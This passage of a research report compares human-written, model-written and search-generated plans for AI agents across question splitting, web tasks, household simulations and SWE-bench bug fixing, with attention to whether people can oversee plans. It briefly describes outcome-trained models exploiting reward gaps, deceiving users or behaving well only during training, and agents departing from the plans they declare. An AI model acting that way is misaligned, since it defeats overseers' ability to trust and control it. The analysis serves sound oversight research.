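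The plan is also missing from the finished system, because *X* learns only the answers. *X* may solve a question in a completely different way from the person. Someone who uses *X* alone has no steps to read and no point between steps at which to stop. Running *H*′ and *X* together would keep the steps visible but take several calls for every question.

### Why imitation matters for the training claim

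*H*′ writes plans, but it is not an outcome-trained planner. It learns by raising the probability that it assigns to the subquestion the person actually wrote:

$$\max_{H'}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P_{H'}\big(Q_i \mid Q,Q_1,A_1,\dots,Q_{i-1},A_{i-1}\big)$$

A similar term covers the final answer. An outcome-trained planner instead maximises its expected reward *R*:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{outcome})\big]$$

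The first formula does not depend on what happens after the planner writes its subquestions. If a city rewarded a planner whenever the council adopted its recommendation, the planner might learn to omit the subquestion about disruption during construction. *H*′ would gain nothing by omitting it, because if the person it imitates usually asked about disruption, the omission would make the imitation worse.

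The training claim can therefore hold even when the authorship claim is false. A planner that imitates people may write every step without having learned a tendency to steer towards a distant result.

*H*′ will also copy the person's mistakes. If the person always forgot about disruption, so will *H*′. The imitation can also become less accurate as *X* improves and its subanswers come to differ from those the person saw, so *H*′ needs fresh human examples throughout training. Not every version of the method would rely on imitation alone. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would derive a reward from the amplified system (the person and *X* working together) and train *X* to maximise it, which can favour answers that score well without being good. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats the version that relies only on imitation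 separately, calling it imitative amplification, and adds a safeguard in which the amplified system inspects the model at intervals during training.

Another difficulty is that developers building *H*′ today would probably start from an existing language model. If that model had already been trained on outcomes, later imitation training might leave some of its earlier habits in place.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

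Ought generalised this preference into what it called process supervision, in which developers build a system from steps that people can understand, and train it either to imitate human steps or to produce steps that people endorse. Under outcome supervision, developers instead reward whatever leads to good final results. Reppert and colleagues give two reasons for preferring process supervision, building on an argument that two of them, Stuhlmüller and Byun, made in 2022.

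For some work, the final result is a poor guide to quality. Nobody can score a twenty-year forecast in time to train on it, and its value today depends on the assumptions and evidence behind it. A model trained only on whether readers like its forecasts may learn to write ones that look systematic but are worse in ways that are hard to measure. Training on outcomes also rewards a model for exploiting any gap between the measured outcome and the desired one, even if that means deceiving its users. In the extreme case, a model might behave well during training and badly after release.

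Under process supervision, the model can write the plan instead of a person. A developer can let the model propose a step and reward it if a person judges the step sensible before its results are known. MONA, a later training method, develops this idea for planners. The reward then doesn't depend on distant outcomes, but the model still has an incentive to propose steps that look sensible to that person.

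The main objection to human-style splits is that they may limit performance. A model restricted to steps that people would write or endorse can't use a better method that nobody would think of or could follow. Supporters of splitting have provided some of the evidence for this. Christiano and colleagues wrote that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, so they thought it important that *X* could depart from the human split. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless tools for process supervision improved a great deal. A developer with a working human split can usually raise its score by training all the parts together on the final result, but the parts may then no longer do what their labels suggest.

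The cap is probably higher than it first appears. A model that imitates human splits is not limited to what one person could achieve, because it can call on *X* as often as needed and *X* keeps improving. Christiano and colleagues compare the ideal result to an exponentially large team of copies of *H*. Such a team could do an enormous amount of work, but it would organise the work as *H* would and miss any approach that depends on not dividing the problem.

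Early comparisons were inconclusive. Reppert and colleagues summarise a study of mathematical word problems in which feedback on the process made the reasoning steps more correct but needed more human labelling. The later gains from reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics fit Ought's fears, but they are weaker evidence about transit policy or long-range forecasts, where a reliable outcome may arrive too late to use as a reward.

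### Models that write their own subquestions

By the early 2020s, models could break questions into useful parts without thousands of human-written examples. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that when models answered every part of a compound question correctly, they still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. This error rate fell when a model asked itself follow-up questions and answered them.

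*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared three prompting methods, each using instructions and a few worked examples. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers, all in one call. In the second method, it writes subquestions and their answers in one call. In factored decomposition, it writes the subquestions, answers each one in a fresh context, and then combines the answers. Splitting questions up made the written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflected how the model reached its answer. A model given only one subquestion has less opportunity to adjust its answer to fit a conclusion already in its context.

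This supports the checking claim, including for model-written splits. But reasoning can still be faithful when the subquestions are badly chosen, and the call that chooses them sees the whole question. In MAKER's 2025 multiplication experiment, model calls voted on the split itself, so no single call decided it. Automated workflow search moves further from human examples, since a program tries many splits and keeps those that score best.

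## Web and household tasks: the same executor given different plans

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) came close to giving the same executor a person's plan and a model's plan for the same task, which none of the question-splitting experiments did. They had one model attempt 104 tasks on live websites with three kinds of plan. One task was to find the GameStop shop nearest to a given postcode and set it as the home store.

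### One executor, three plans

A plan in this experiment is a short list of subgoals. For each subgoal, the executor reads a text version of the current page, picks an action (a click, a form entry, a web address or a Google search), sees the result and picks another. A separate model call then checks whether the executor has reached the subgoal. If a subgoal keeps failing, the model may revise the plan once. The executor therefore acts as a small agent within each subgoal but does not choose the subgoals. In the main runs, gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the model plans, carried out all three kinds of plan and judged the results.

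The human plans come from expert annotations in the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, which mark the points that any successful attempt must pass through. gpt-5-nano turned these annotations into short instructions, and the researchers corrected them by hand. For example, they changed a check on whether the user was searching for a PlayStation 5 into an instruction to search for one. This report counts the plans as human-written because people chose the steps. But the annotators had evidently seen pages beyond the homepage, while the model had only the homepage when it planned.

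The model wrote its own plans in two forms. One was ordinary English. The other was the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which researchers created in 1998 so that planning programs could compete on the same problems. PDDL describes a situation as a set of facts *s*. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. An action is available if all its preconditions are in *s*, and taking it produces a new set of facts:

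$$s'=\big(s\setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big)\cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if every action is available when its turn comes and the final set of facts includes the goal. People usually write the action definitions, and a search program looks for a valid plan.

Aghzal and colleagues used PDDL more loosely. Their model wrote the steps first and was then instructed to write definitions that fit them. So these plans had not passed any independent test, unlike a machine-checked mathematical proof. Any benefit had to come from the terse notation or from the written effects, which the checking call could compare with the page.

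One task was to find the deals on offer at Great Escape, one of the Six Flags amusement parks. The human plan had two steps: go to the park's page, then to its ticket store. The free-text plan had five:

1. Choose Great Escape as the preferred park.
2. Find the park's deals section and open it.
3. Record every deal there.
4. If there is no such section, look for offers on the ticket and price pages.
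5. Report each deal with its discount, conditions and how to claim it, or suggest what to do next if there are none.

The PDDL plan had three: `(open_deals_section)`, `(select_park "Great Escape Park")` and `(extract_deals)`.

The human plan goes straight to the ticket store, which the free-text plan reaches only as a fallback. The human plan also has no step for reading the deals, probably because the annotations mostly recorded which pages to reach.

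The run with the PDDL plan failed at `select_park`. The executor searched Google, opened a result for a different park, moved to a page listing the chain's sites, and tried and failed three times to pick Great Escape from a menu. The run ended without finding any deals. Choosing a park from a menu is a very small step, and few people reading the plan would have expected it to be the one that failed.

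### Good plans, poor execution

| gpt-5-nano, average over the tasks | Human plan | Free-text plan | PDDL plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals in the plan | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Actions taken | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Model's steps that match some human step | – | 70.6% | 84.6% |
| Human steps that the model split into several | – | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing from the model's plan | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |

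(The paper's text once gives the free-text match as 79.6%. The 70.6% in its table is consistent with the 29.4% of steps that it lists as unmatched.)

The model's plans rarely left out anything the annotators thought necessary. Its free-text plans were longer mainly because they split the work into smaller steps and added unnecessary ones. Runs with human plans did better than runs with the model's free-text plans, but most of that gap closed when the same model wrote its plans in PDDL, a stricter format.

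Even with a human plan, gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal on only 38.5% of tasks and succeeded on 36.4%. Two other inexpensive models did worse with the same plans. Anthropic's claude-haiku-4.5 succeeded on 29.2% of tasks and Google's gemini-flash-2.5 on 17.3%. The Gemini model had the lowest success rate even though its own plans were the most compact of the three models', at 3.19 subgoals in PDDL, and about as short as the human plans.

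The errors were mostly basic. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the addresses it tried to open did not exist. One action in six took place on another website. In one case, which a better plan would not have prevented, the executor had to filter by the "Safety" department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices.

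One round of replanning raised success substantially but moved the plans further from the human ones. For free-text plans, the share of matching steps fell to 65.0%. For PDDL plans, that share stayed the same, but missing human steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of that rise may be an artefact of the instructions, which told the model to list only the remaining steps if it thought the old plan was worth saving. Aghzal and colleagues attribute the higher success to the model having explored the site before replanning.

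This makes the advantage of the human plans harder to interpret. The annotators already knew things about the site that the model learned only by trying and failing, so their plans may have worked better because of that knowledge and not because people plan better than models. Someone who approves a plan before the run starts is also approving the version written with the least information. The version that works better is written after the first failure, and nobody approves it unless the software stops to ask again.

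The measured success rates are rough. gpt-5-nano judged whether each run had succeeded, including its own runs, and the researchers agreed with 43 of the 50 final verdicts they checked by hand. With 104 tasks, a success rate near 36% has a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. Judging and sampling errors are too small to explain the low success rate with human plans, but they could explain the small gap between human and PDDL plans.

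### The form of the plan and the model that follows it

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, separated the planner from the executor. They used WebArena, a benchmark that runs on private copies of websites such as a shop and a code repository, so that every attempt starts from the same state. First they ran five models without a separate planner on 381 tasks, five times each. The 158 tasks that no model solved in any run became the test set.

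A planner then received the task and a screenshot of the first page, and wrote a single plan, never revised, in one of four forms: a numbered list of subgoals, an unordered checklist of conditions to meet, pseudocode with loops and branches, or a paragraph of prose. An executor received the plan and could take up to 30 actions. The planner and executor were each one of three models (GPT 4.1-mini, Qwen 2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so all the plans were model-written. The researchers tried all nine pairings, with five runs of each form.

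The best result came when Gemini carried out numbered lists written by GPT 4.1-mini, solving 10.7% of the tasks at least once in five runs. Zambrano and colleagues report that the best form of plan depends on the model. Qwen as executor did best with checklists, and GPT 4.1-mini often did best with prose. These differences are small in absolute terms. One task is 0.6 of a percentage point, so scores of 5.1% and 4.4% differ by a single task.

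Averaging the published results over every other choice gives steadier figures. Each figure below is the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs.

| What varies | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Model that carries out the plan | 4.5% (Qwen) | 7.9% (Gemini) |
| Model that writes the plan | 5.5% (Qwen and Gemini) | 6.5% (GPT 4.1-mini) |
| Form of the plan | 5.1% (pseudocode) | 6.3% (prose) |

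The choice of executor mattered about three times as much as the choice of planner or form. Aghzal and colleagues also traced the trouble to execution, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest executor in their experiment and the strongest in this one. Some of that difference may come from how the software presents pages and actions to a model. In Aghzal and colleagues' experiment, 34% of gpt-5-nano's actions were invalid when it had to describe the page element to act on, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list.

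Zambrano and colleagues also claim that planning made unachievable tasks achievable, because the planned runs solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the planned runs together made 195 attempts at each task, while the unplanned runs had made only 25. The number of unsolved tasks was also still falling when the unplanned runs stopped, from 188 after one round to 158 after five. More unplanned attempts would probably have solved some of the 45, but the study did not include a new set of them for comparison.

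They compared fixed plans with an agent that rewrites its plan before every action. When the same model filled both roles, a fixed numbered list matched the agent's average success per run with GPT 4.1-mini (2.1% for both) and did worse with Qwen (2.1% against 2.8%) and Gemini (3.0% against 3.7%). Fixed prose plans did better than the agent with GPT 4.1-mini and Gemini, and slightly worse with Qwen.

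The replanning agent also failed in ways that a fixed list makes less likely. When asked to reduce a product's price by 10%, it worked out the right price and entered it. It then took off another 10% without saving the change, and kept cutting the price until its 30 actions ran out.

### Whether the executor keeps to the plan

A person who approved a plan needs to know whether the executor followed it, as well as whether it succeeded. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three small or inexpensive models followed their plans: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The benchmarks included WebArena; Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks; and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

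In one arrangement, a model wrote a plan and then received it in the prompt for ReAct, a standard agent loop in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action, looks at the result and repeats. The software did not force the model to follow the plan. A program then matched the planned steps to the model's actions. It counted the plan as followed if all the steps it could match appeared in the planned order, with any number of extra actions in between.

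By this fairly generous test, the agents kept 22–27% of their plans in ALFWorld, 28–45% in Mind2Web and 42–68% in WebArena, depending on the model. In ALFWorld, the share fell sharply with plan length, from 37–50% of plans with four or five steps to 5–21% of those with six or seven and almost none of the longer ones.

Many departures are harmless or even sensible. In one example, the task was to heat a tomato and throw it away, and the plan had separate branches for finding the tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then sensibly went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. It spent the rest of the listed actions opening, closing and examining the microwave, and never reached the bin. The matching program cannot distinguish good improvisation from a lapse. People also don't easily agree on what counts as keeping a plan. Two annotators who judged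 100 runs agreed on 71 of them, which is only modestly better than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.35). The percentages are therefore evidence that departures are common, but not precise rates.

The order of steps can be crucial to the person approving a plan. Suppose the manager of the espresso firm approves a plan to confirm delivery dates with a new supplier and then cancel the contract with the old one. An agent that skips the first step and carries out the second has taken only actions she approved, but it has left the firm without parts. The matching program also allows extra actions, so a run can count as faithful even if it contains actions she never saw.

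The same would presumably happen to a plan she wrote herself if she passed it to the agent as advice. Oota and colleagues tested only model-written plans, but nothing in the agent loop would make the agent follow a human-written plan more closely. The authorship claim therefore holds only if a person chose the steps and software hands them out one at a time.

Oota and colleagues built executors of this kind. The simplest, the predefined executor, follows a complete plan without revising it. The sequential executor revises the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and passes them to worker calls, and the search executor tries several whole plans and keeps the best run. These executors fix the order of the steps by construction, but they cannot guarantee that the work gets finished, so someone who approves a long plan may get only the first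 part of it. With a limit of 24 actions in ALFWorld, the predefined executor completed every step of its plan on 54–73% of tasks, and the hierarchical one on 30–41%.

### Judging a plan by reading it

In the same experiments, a separate model scored each plan from 0 to 3. It was given roughly the information an approver would have: the task, the available tools and the plan, but nothing about what happened next. In ALFWorld, these scores barely predicted which tasks would succeed. The correlation between score and success was never stronger than 0.181, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

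DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 whether it received them as advice or the sequential executor enforced them, but the success rate was 48% with advice and 64% with enforcement. Its search plans scored lower, at 2.53, yet 91% of those runs succeeded. The correlation between plan score and success was also weak for predefined plans, which the executor had to follow, so unfaithful execution does not fully explain the weak correlation.

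This is partly because most of the plans scored well, with averages usually above 2.4, and scores that are nearly all high cannot predict much. Household chores are also easy to plan, and a terrible plan might well have stood out. The judge was also a model, and only a study of people would show whether they judge plans better or worse than it did. Still, an approver who reads a sound plan for a simple chore learns little about whether the chore will get done.

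### Fixed plans compared with autonomous agents

Aghzal and colleagues did not run an agent without a plan, so their experiment cannot show parity directly. Oota and colleagues ran a plain ReAct agent with no plan. For an approver, the most relevant comparison is between that agent and the predefined executor, because a person could read and accept the whole predefined plan before anything ran.

| Benchmark | Model | Agent without a plan | Fixed plan, enforced |
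|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| | Qwen | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| | Gemma | 11.2% | 51.5% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| | Qwen | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| | Gemma | 5.1% | 14.7% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5% | 37.2% |
| | Qwen | 33.2% | 36.4% |
| | Gemma | 31.8% | 29.0% |

On household chores, the fixed plan matched or beat the agent with all three models. It won by a wide margin with Gemma, which did very poorly without a fixed plan. On web tasks, the fixed plan beat the agent in some cases and lost in others. It lost by the most with DeepSeek on WebArena, where a plan written before anyone has seen the site is most likely to be wrong about it.

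The more elaborate executors did better. DeepSeek reached 84.0% in ALFWorld with hierarchical plans and 91.8% with search. The search method carried out about three plans per task, each from a fresh start, and a judge chose among the finished runs. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, since the plain agent reached 52.6% with three attempts and the same judge. Search requires returning to the starting state between runs, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but not after a contract has been cancelled. The approver would also have to accept several plans at once, knowing that the system would carry out all of them.

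Models were poor at choosing among these four structures. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark that Oota and colleagues tested, using the single best structure for every task worked better than letting the model choose one for each task. This comparison favors the fixed structure, because the researchers could identify the best one only after seeing the results. Even so, a person could make this planning decision once for a whole class of tasks, after a trial, without apparent loss.

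On these tasks, matching an agent does not seem to require a model-written plan. Aghzal and colleagues' human plans worked at least as well as the model's, and in Oota and colleagues' household tasks an enforced plan was enough to match an agent. No experiment has compared a model running as an agent with the same model following an enforced plan that a person wrote in advance. A person who did not know the website would lack the annotators' advantage and would have to extend the plan as the executor explored, which would take time.

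Poor execution was the main limit on the small models in these studies. The form of the plan mattered less, and there is little sign that having a human or a model write the plan mattered in itself. A stronger executor would make fewer execution mistakes, and the quality of the plan might then affect the outcome more. Tasks with three subgoals would be a poor test of this because they are easy to plan.

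## Fixing software bugs: steps set by engineers, by agents or by automated search

Fixing a bug in a large program takes more planning than setting a home store on a shopping site, and a computer can check the result by running tests. Researchers have used bug fixing to compare systems that follow stages engineers set in advance with agents that choose their own steps. Most comparisons use SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports ("issues") from the code-sharing site GitHub. A system receives an issue and the project's Python code and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as a fix if the changed code passes tests the system has not seen.

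### Agentless

By mid-2024, most systems on SWE-bench were agents that could search files, edit them and run commands in any order, sometimes for 30 or 40 turns. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the agents needed this freedom. Their system, also called Agentless, is a bounded design that follows a human-written plan with the same stages for every issue, and no model call decides what happens next.

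Suppose the espresso firm's web shop charges for delivery twice when a customer changes her address. Agentless would handle a report of this bug as follows.

1. A program lists the project's folders and files. A model call reads the list and the issue and names the files most likely to need changes. A text-similarity search suggests others, and the program keeps three files.
2. Another call sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files. It picks the ones to examine, perhaps `delivery_cost` and `update_address`.
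3. A further call reads the full code of those functions and marks the places to edit. The program repeats this call until it has four sets of places.
4. For each set, the model writes ten candidate patches, working from the marked code and ten lines on either side of it.
5. The model writes 40 versions of a test that should expose the bug. The program runs them on the original code, discards those that don't reproduce the bug, and keeps the commonest of the rest.
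6. The program runs the project's existing tests on all 40 patches, leaving out any test that a model call expects the fix to change. It keeps the patches that break the least, then those that also pass the new test, and submits the one that the model wrote most often.

The results below are for SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 issues.

| System | Who chooses the steps | Model | Issues fixed | Cost per issue |
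|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Engineers | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | The model | GPT-4o | 30.7% | – |
| OpenDevin | The model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| SWE-agent | The model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| SWE-agent | The model | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |

Agentless fixed more issues than any other system with public code. Eight commercial systems did better, the best fixing 43.0% of the issues, but most of their makers published only the finished patches, so outsiders could not see what steps those systems had taken.

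Part of Agentless's lead over SWE-agent comes from writing many patches. When it wrote one patch instead of ten for each set of places to edit, it fixed 80 issues instead of 96, which is still well ahead. Testing the patches mattered about as much, since Agentless fixed 77 issues when it submitted the most common patch without testing.

The fixed stages also let errors compound, because Agentless cannot return to a file that an earlier stage dropped. The files it picked included the right ones for 81.7% of issues, but the functions it picked next covered the right places for only 58.3%, and a single set of edit locations did so for about 49%. The commercial agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to where the fault was, and about equally well on the others. Xia and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage to their tools for searching code.

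Engineers can include steps for recovering from failure in a fixed plan. *PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed workflow that improves its best patch after a failed test instead of starting again. If a whole batch of patches makes no progress, the program repeats the search for the fault. Adding this loop raised the share of Lite issues it fixed from 41.7% to 45.3%. Engineers chose the workflow's stages, but within the repair stage the model writes a plan of several steps for each patch and then follows it.

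Li and colleagues divide repair systems into those with "human-based" and "agent-based" planning, which is close to this report's distinction between human-written and model-written plans. They compare the systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human developers had checked, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout.

| System | Who chooses the steps | Issues fixed | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
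| PatchPilot | Engineers | 53.6% | $0.99 |
| OpenHands | The model | 53.0% | $2.19 |
| AutoCodeRover | The model | 51.8% | $4.50 |
| Agentless | Engineers | 50.8% | $1.19 |

With 500 issues, each score has a sampling error of about four points either way, so these four are effectively tied. This matches the performance of a human-written plan at roughly half the price or less. However, the systems also differ in their tools and in how many patches they try, and Li and colleagues took their rivals' scores from published logs and papers, so this is not a clean test of who should write the plan.

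Li and colleagues themselves ran PatchPilot and OpenHands three times each with GPT-4o, on 45 issues that both had solved before. PatchPilot solved 30, 32 and 35 of them, and OpenHands solved 15, 20 and 21. Li and colleagues conclude that human planning is more stable, but three runs are too few to show that, since the two systems' results varied by similar amounts. It is much clearer that PatchPilot solved more issues and cost less, averaging $12.65 a run compared with $33.69 for OpenHands.

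### Agents pull ahead

The two kinds of system did not stay tied. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for both, including scores for the paper's own model, Kimi-Dev. A selection of these scores shows that researchers have rarely tried the same model in both kinds of system.

| Model | Stages fixed by engineers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 49.0% |
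| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 62.3% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | – | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | – | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 57.6% | – |
| Kimi-Dev | 60.4% | 48.6% |

By 2025 the best agent in this list scored 14.5 points higher than the best fixed workflow, but the two used different models, and the model makes a very large difference. Across the three Claude models run in the same agent software, SWE-Agent, scores rose by almost 24 points between October 2024 and May 2025. The only two models with a score in both columns did better with fixed stages.

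Those two comparisons favour the fixed stages, which produced 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue while the agent had one attempt. With a single patch and a single test, Kimi-Dev fixed 48.0% of issues using fixed stages, almost exactly its score as an agent. Extra attempts helped the agent more. It produced at least one correct patch for 74.0% of issues within ten attempts, while the fixed stages needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. This suggests that an agent's freedom lets it find a wider range of solutions, although the agent version had also received some extra training.

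Yang and colleagues started from an existing model with 72 billion parameters and trained it to do the two jobs in an Agentless-style workflow, fixing a bug and writing a test for it. In the last stage of this training, they used reinforcement learning on the code-editing step and rewarded a patch only if it passed all the tests for its issue. They then trained the model on 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent, and it became a reasonable agent. It matched the original model's best agent score with only about a fiftieth as much of this data as the original model needed.

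What a model learns in steps chosen by engineers can carry over, though imperfectly, to choosing its own steps. When Kimi-Dev had not yet been trained on any agent runs, it did worse as an agent after reinforcement learning than before. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had become too used to the fixed format. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on which arrangement the developers trained the model for, and a model trained mostly as an agent would probably score lower in fixed stages than it could if trained for them.

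The agent's plan also comes partly from people. SWE-Agent's instructions suggest five stages: explore the code, reproduce the error, edit, run the test again, and check unusual cases. The model may skip or repeat any of them, and it decides when it has finished. Much of the difference between SWE-Agent and Agentless is that SWE-Agent may depart from the plan a person wrote.

In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of splitting a task with one small model, GPT-4o-mini, on shorter problems. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, the ReAct agent loop scored 89.9%, against 82.5% for a plan written in advance. On hard maths problems the plan did better, scoring 52.1% against 44.7% for the loop. Liu and colleagues think the loop suits programming because code improves through repeated correction. When they varied the sizes of the planner and the executor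 separately, a larger executor raised accuracy far more than a larger planner, in line with the results on web tasks.

Developers moved away from fixed stages gradually. *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025) still uses them to train and test a model, but its search for the fault is shorter than in Agentless so that the model can spend more of its reasoning on the repair. Engineers decide less of what happens when their plan has fewer, larger steps.

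SWE-bench became a less reliable measure. Xia and colleagues had already found that 4.3% of the issues in the Lite set contained the exact solution, 10.0% left out essential information and 5.0% suggested a wrong solution, though removing these issues hardly changed the ranking. The Verified set was meant to be cleaner, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it and dropped it as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82 of the set's 500 problems) had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training. These defects matter less in a comparison of two methods using the same model than in a comparison of an old model working in fixed stages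 with a new one running as an agent. The 14.5-point gap comes from the second kind of comparison, and some of it may be due to memorization.

### Workflows that a model designs in advance

Agentless is a workflow, a program that calls a model in a set order with set instructions. Its engineers settled the details by trying alternatives and counting how many bugs each one fixed. A model can also do this trial and error, in which case the model writes the standing plan.

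Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), used GPT-4 to design agent systems. The search starts with an archive of hand-designed methods and their scores. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a short Python function, then revises it twice to make sure it is new. A program runs the function on sample questions, with GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, as the executor. If the code crashes, GPT-4 tries up to five times to repair it. The new design and its score go into the archive, and the cycle repeats for 25 or 30 rounds.

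The programs that Hu and colleagues call agents only answered single questions in their experiments. The best design for a set of visual puzzles had the executor write several answers, improve them using feedback from model calls assigned different expert roles, and combine the best. GPT-4 had come up with the parts of this design in rounds 3, 5, 11 and 12.

The discovered designs beat the best hand-designed method by 13.6 points on reading comprehension and 14.4 on maths. On general knowledge and graduate-level science, the margins were 3.7 and 3.0 points, about the size of the sampling error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, however well a program organised the work.

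*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches more systematically. It keeps its workflows in a tree, where each branch is a change to an earlier workflow.

1. The search begins with an almost empty workflow. A program runs it five times on a fifth of the questions and keeps those whose scores vary most, since they say most about whether a change helps.
2. The program picks a workflow to improve, from the best so far and the original one.
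3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads that workflow, its errors and the record of earlier changes to it. It then makes one change, such as rewording an instruction or adding a step in which several answers go to a vote.
4. The program runs the new workflow five times on the sample questions.
5. It records the score, and whether the change helped, so that later rounds can avoid the same mistake.
6. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop rising.

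In the second step, a workflow *i* with score *s*ᵢ has this chance of selection among *n* candidates:

$$P(i)=\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})}}$$

The first term gives every candidate some chance of being chosen, so that the search doesn't get stuck improving one mediocre idea, and the second favours candidates with high scores. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so each of four candidates has at least a 5% chance.

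People still contribute to the plan by supplying ready-made steps such as "review and revise" and "test". These steps seem to be a convenience, since the search scored 93.1% without them and 93.5% with them on one set of maths problems.

The table gives the scores with GPT-4o-mini as the executor.

| Test | One direct call | Best hand-designed method | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
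| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| Python functions (MBPP) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |

AFlow averaged 80.3, compared with 76.0 for the best single hand-designed method, a vote over five answers. The 5.7% improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is relative, and equals 4.3 points. The largest gain was on MBPP, where the search found a workflow in which the model writes and runs tests. Human designers had already found this technique, and Agentless also uses it.

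ADAS averaged 67.2 here, below the 72.8 of a single direct call, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues used a different executor and were running a rival's method, so their result doesn't refute the earlier ones. It still shows that 30 rounds of search can produce a workflow that scores below a single direct call.

Models also have trouble writing a good workflow in one attempt. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2025) scored models on how closely their workflows matched reference ones. GPT-4 scored 67.3 out of 100 for putting steps in order and 52.5 for identifying which steps depend on others. The references came largely from GPT-4 itself, after filtering and some human checks, so other good workflows may have lost marks. Still, the low scores help to explain why AFlow tests its workflows instead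 of relying on the first draft.

These results don't isolate the effect of who wrote the workflow. The hand-designed methods were general recipes that nobody had adapted to these tests, while the search revised each workflow for up to 20 or 30 rounds using sample questions from the same test. A fair comparison would give an engineer the same questions and the same number of revisions. Reppert and colleagues got better results by revising their task splits by hand, which suggests that the engineer would do well.

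Neither paper compares its workflows with a strong autonomous agent. On HumanEval, AFlow scored 94.7% with GPT-4o-mini, higher than the 89.9% that Liu and colleagues report for a ReAct loop with the same model, but the set-ups differed and GPT-4o-mini is a small model. AFlow's lead over the best hand-designed method on that test also fell from 3.1 points to 1.5 when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out the steps, though scores were already close to perfect. Hu and colleagues tested only single-step questions, and AFlow's programming tests ask for short functions, so it remains unclear whether a workflow found by search could match an agent at repairing a whole project.

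### Reading a workflow once

A workflow found by automated search exists before the task arrives, unlike the plans that models wrote for web and household tasks. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes one run of AFlow that cost about $44. The run produced a Python script that calls a model to generate a solution, then to improve it, and then to check the essential tools. Anyone can read the script before using it, and it makes the same calls in the same order every time it runs.

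Suppose the espresso firm handles 500 bug reports a year, all with the same frozen workflow. If an engineer spends a working day reading and testing that workflow, that comes to about a minute per report. In a day, she can run it on old bugs, ask a colleague about an odd instruction, and delete a step to see what happens. If a model instead wrote a new plan for each report, the same total time would give her about a minute to check each plan.

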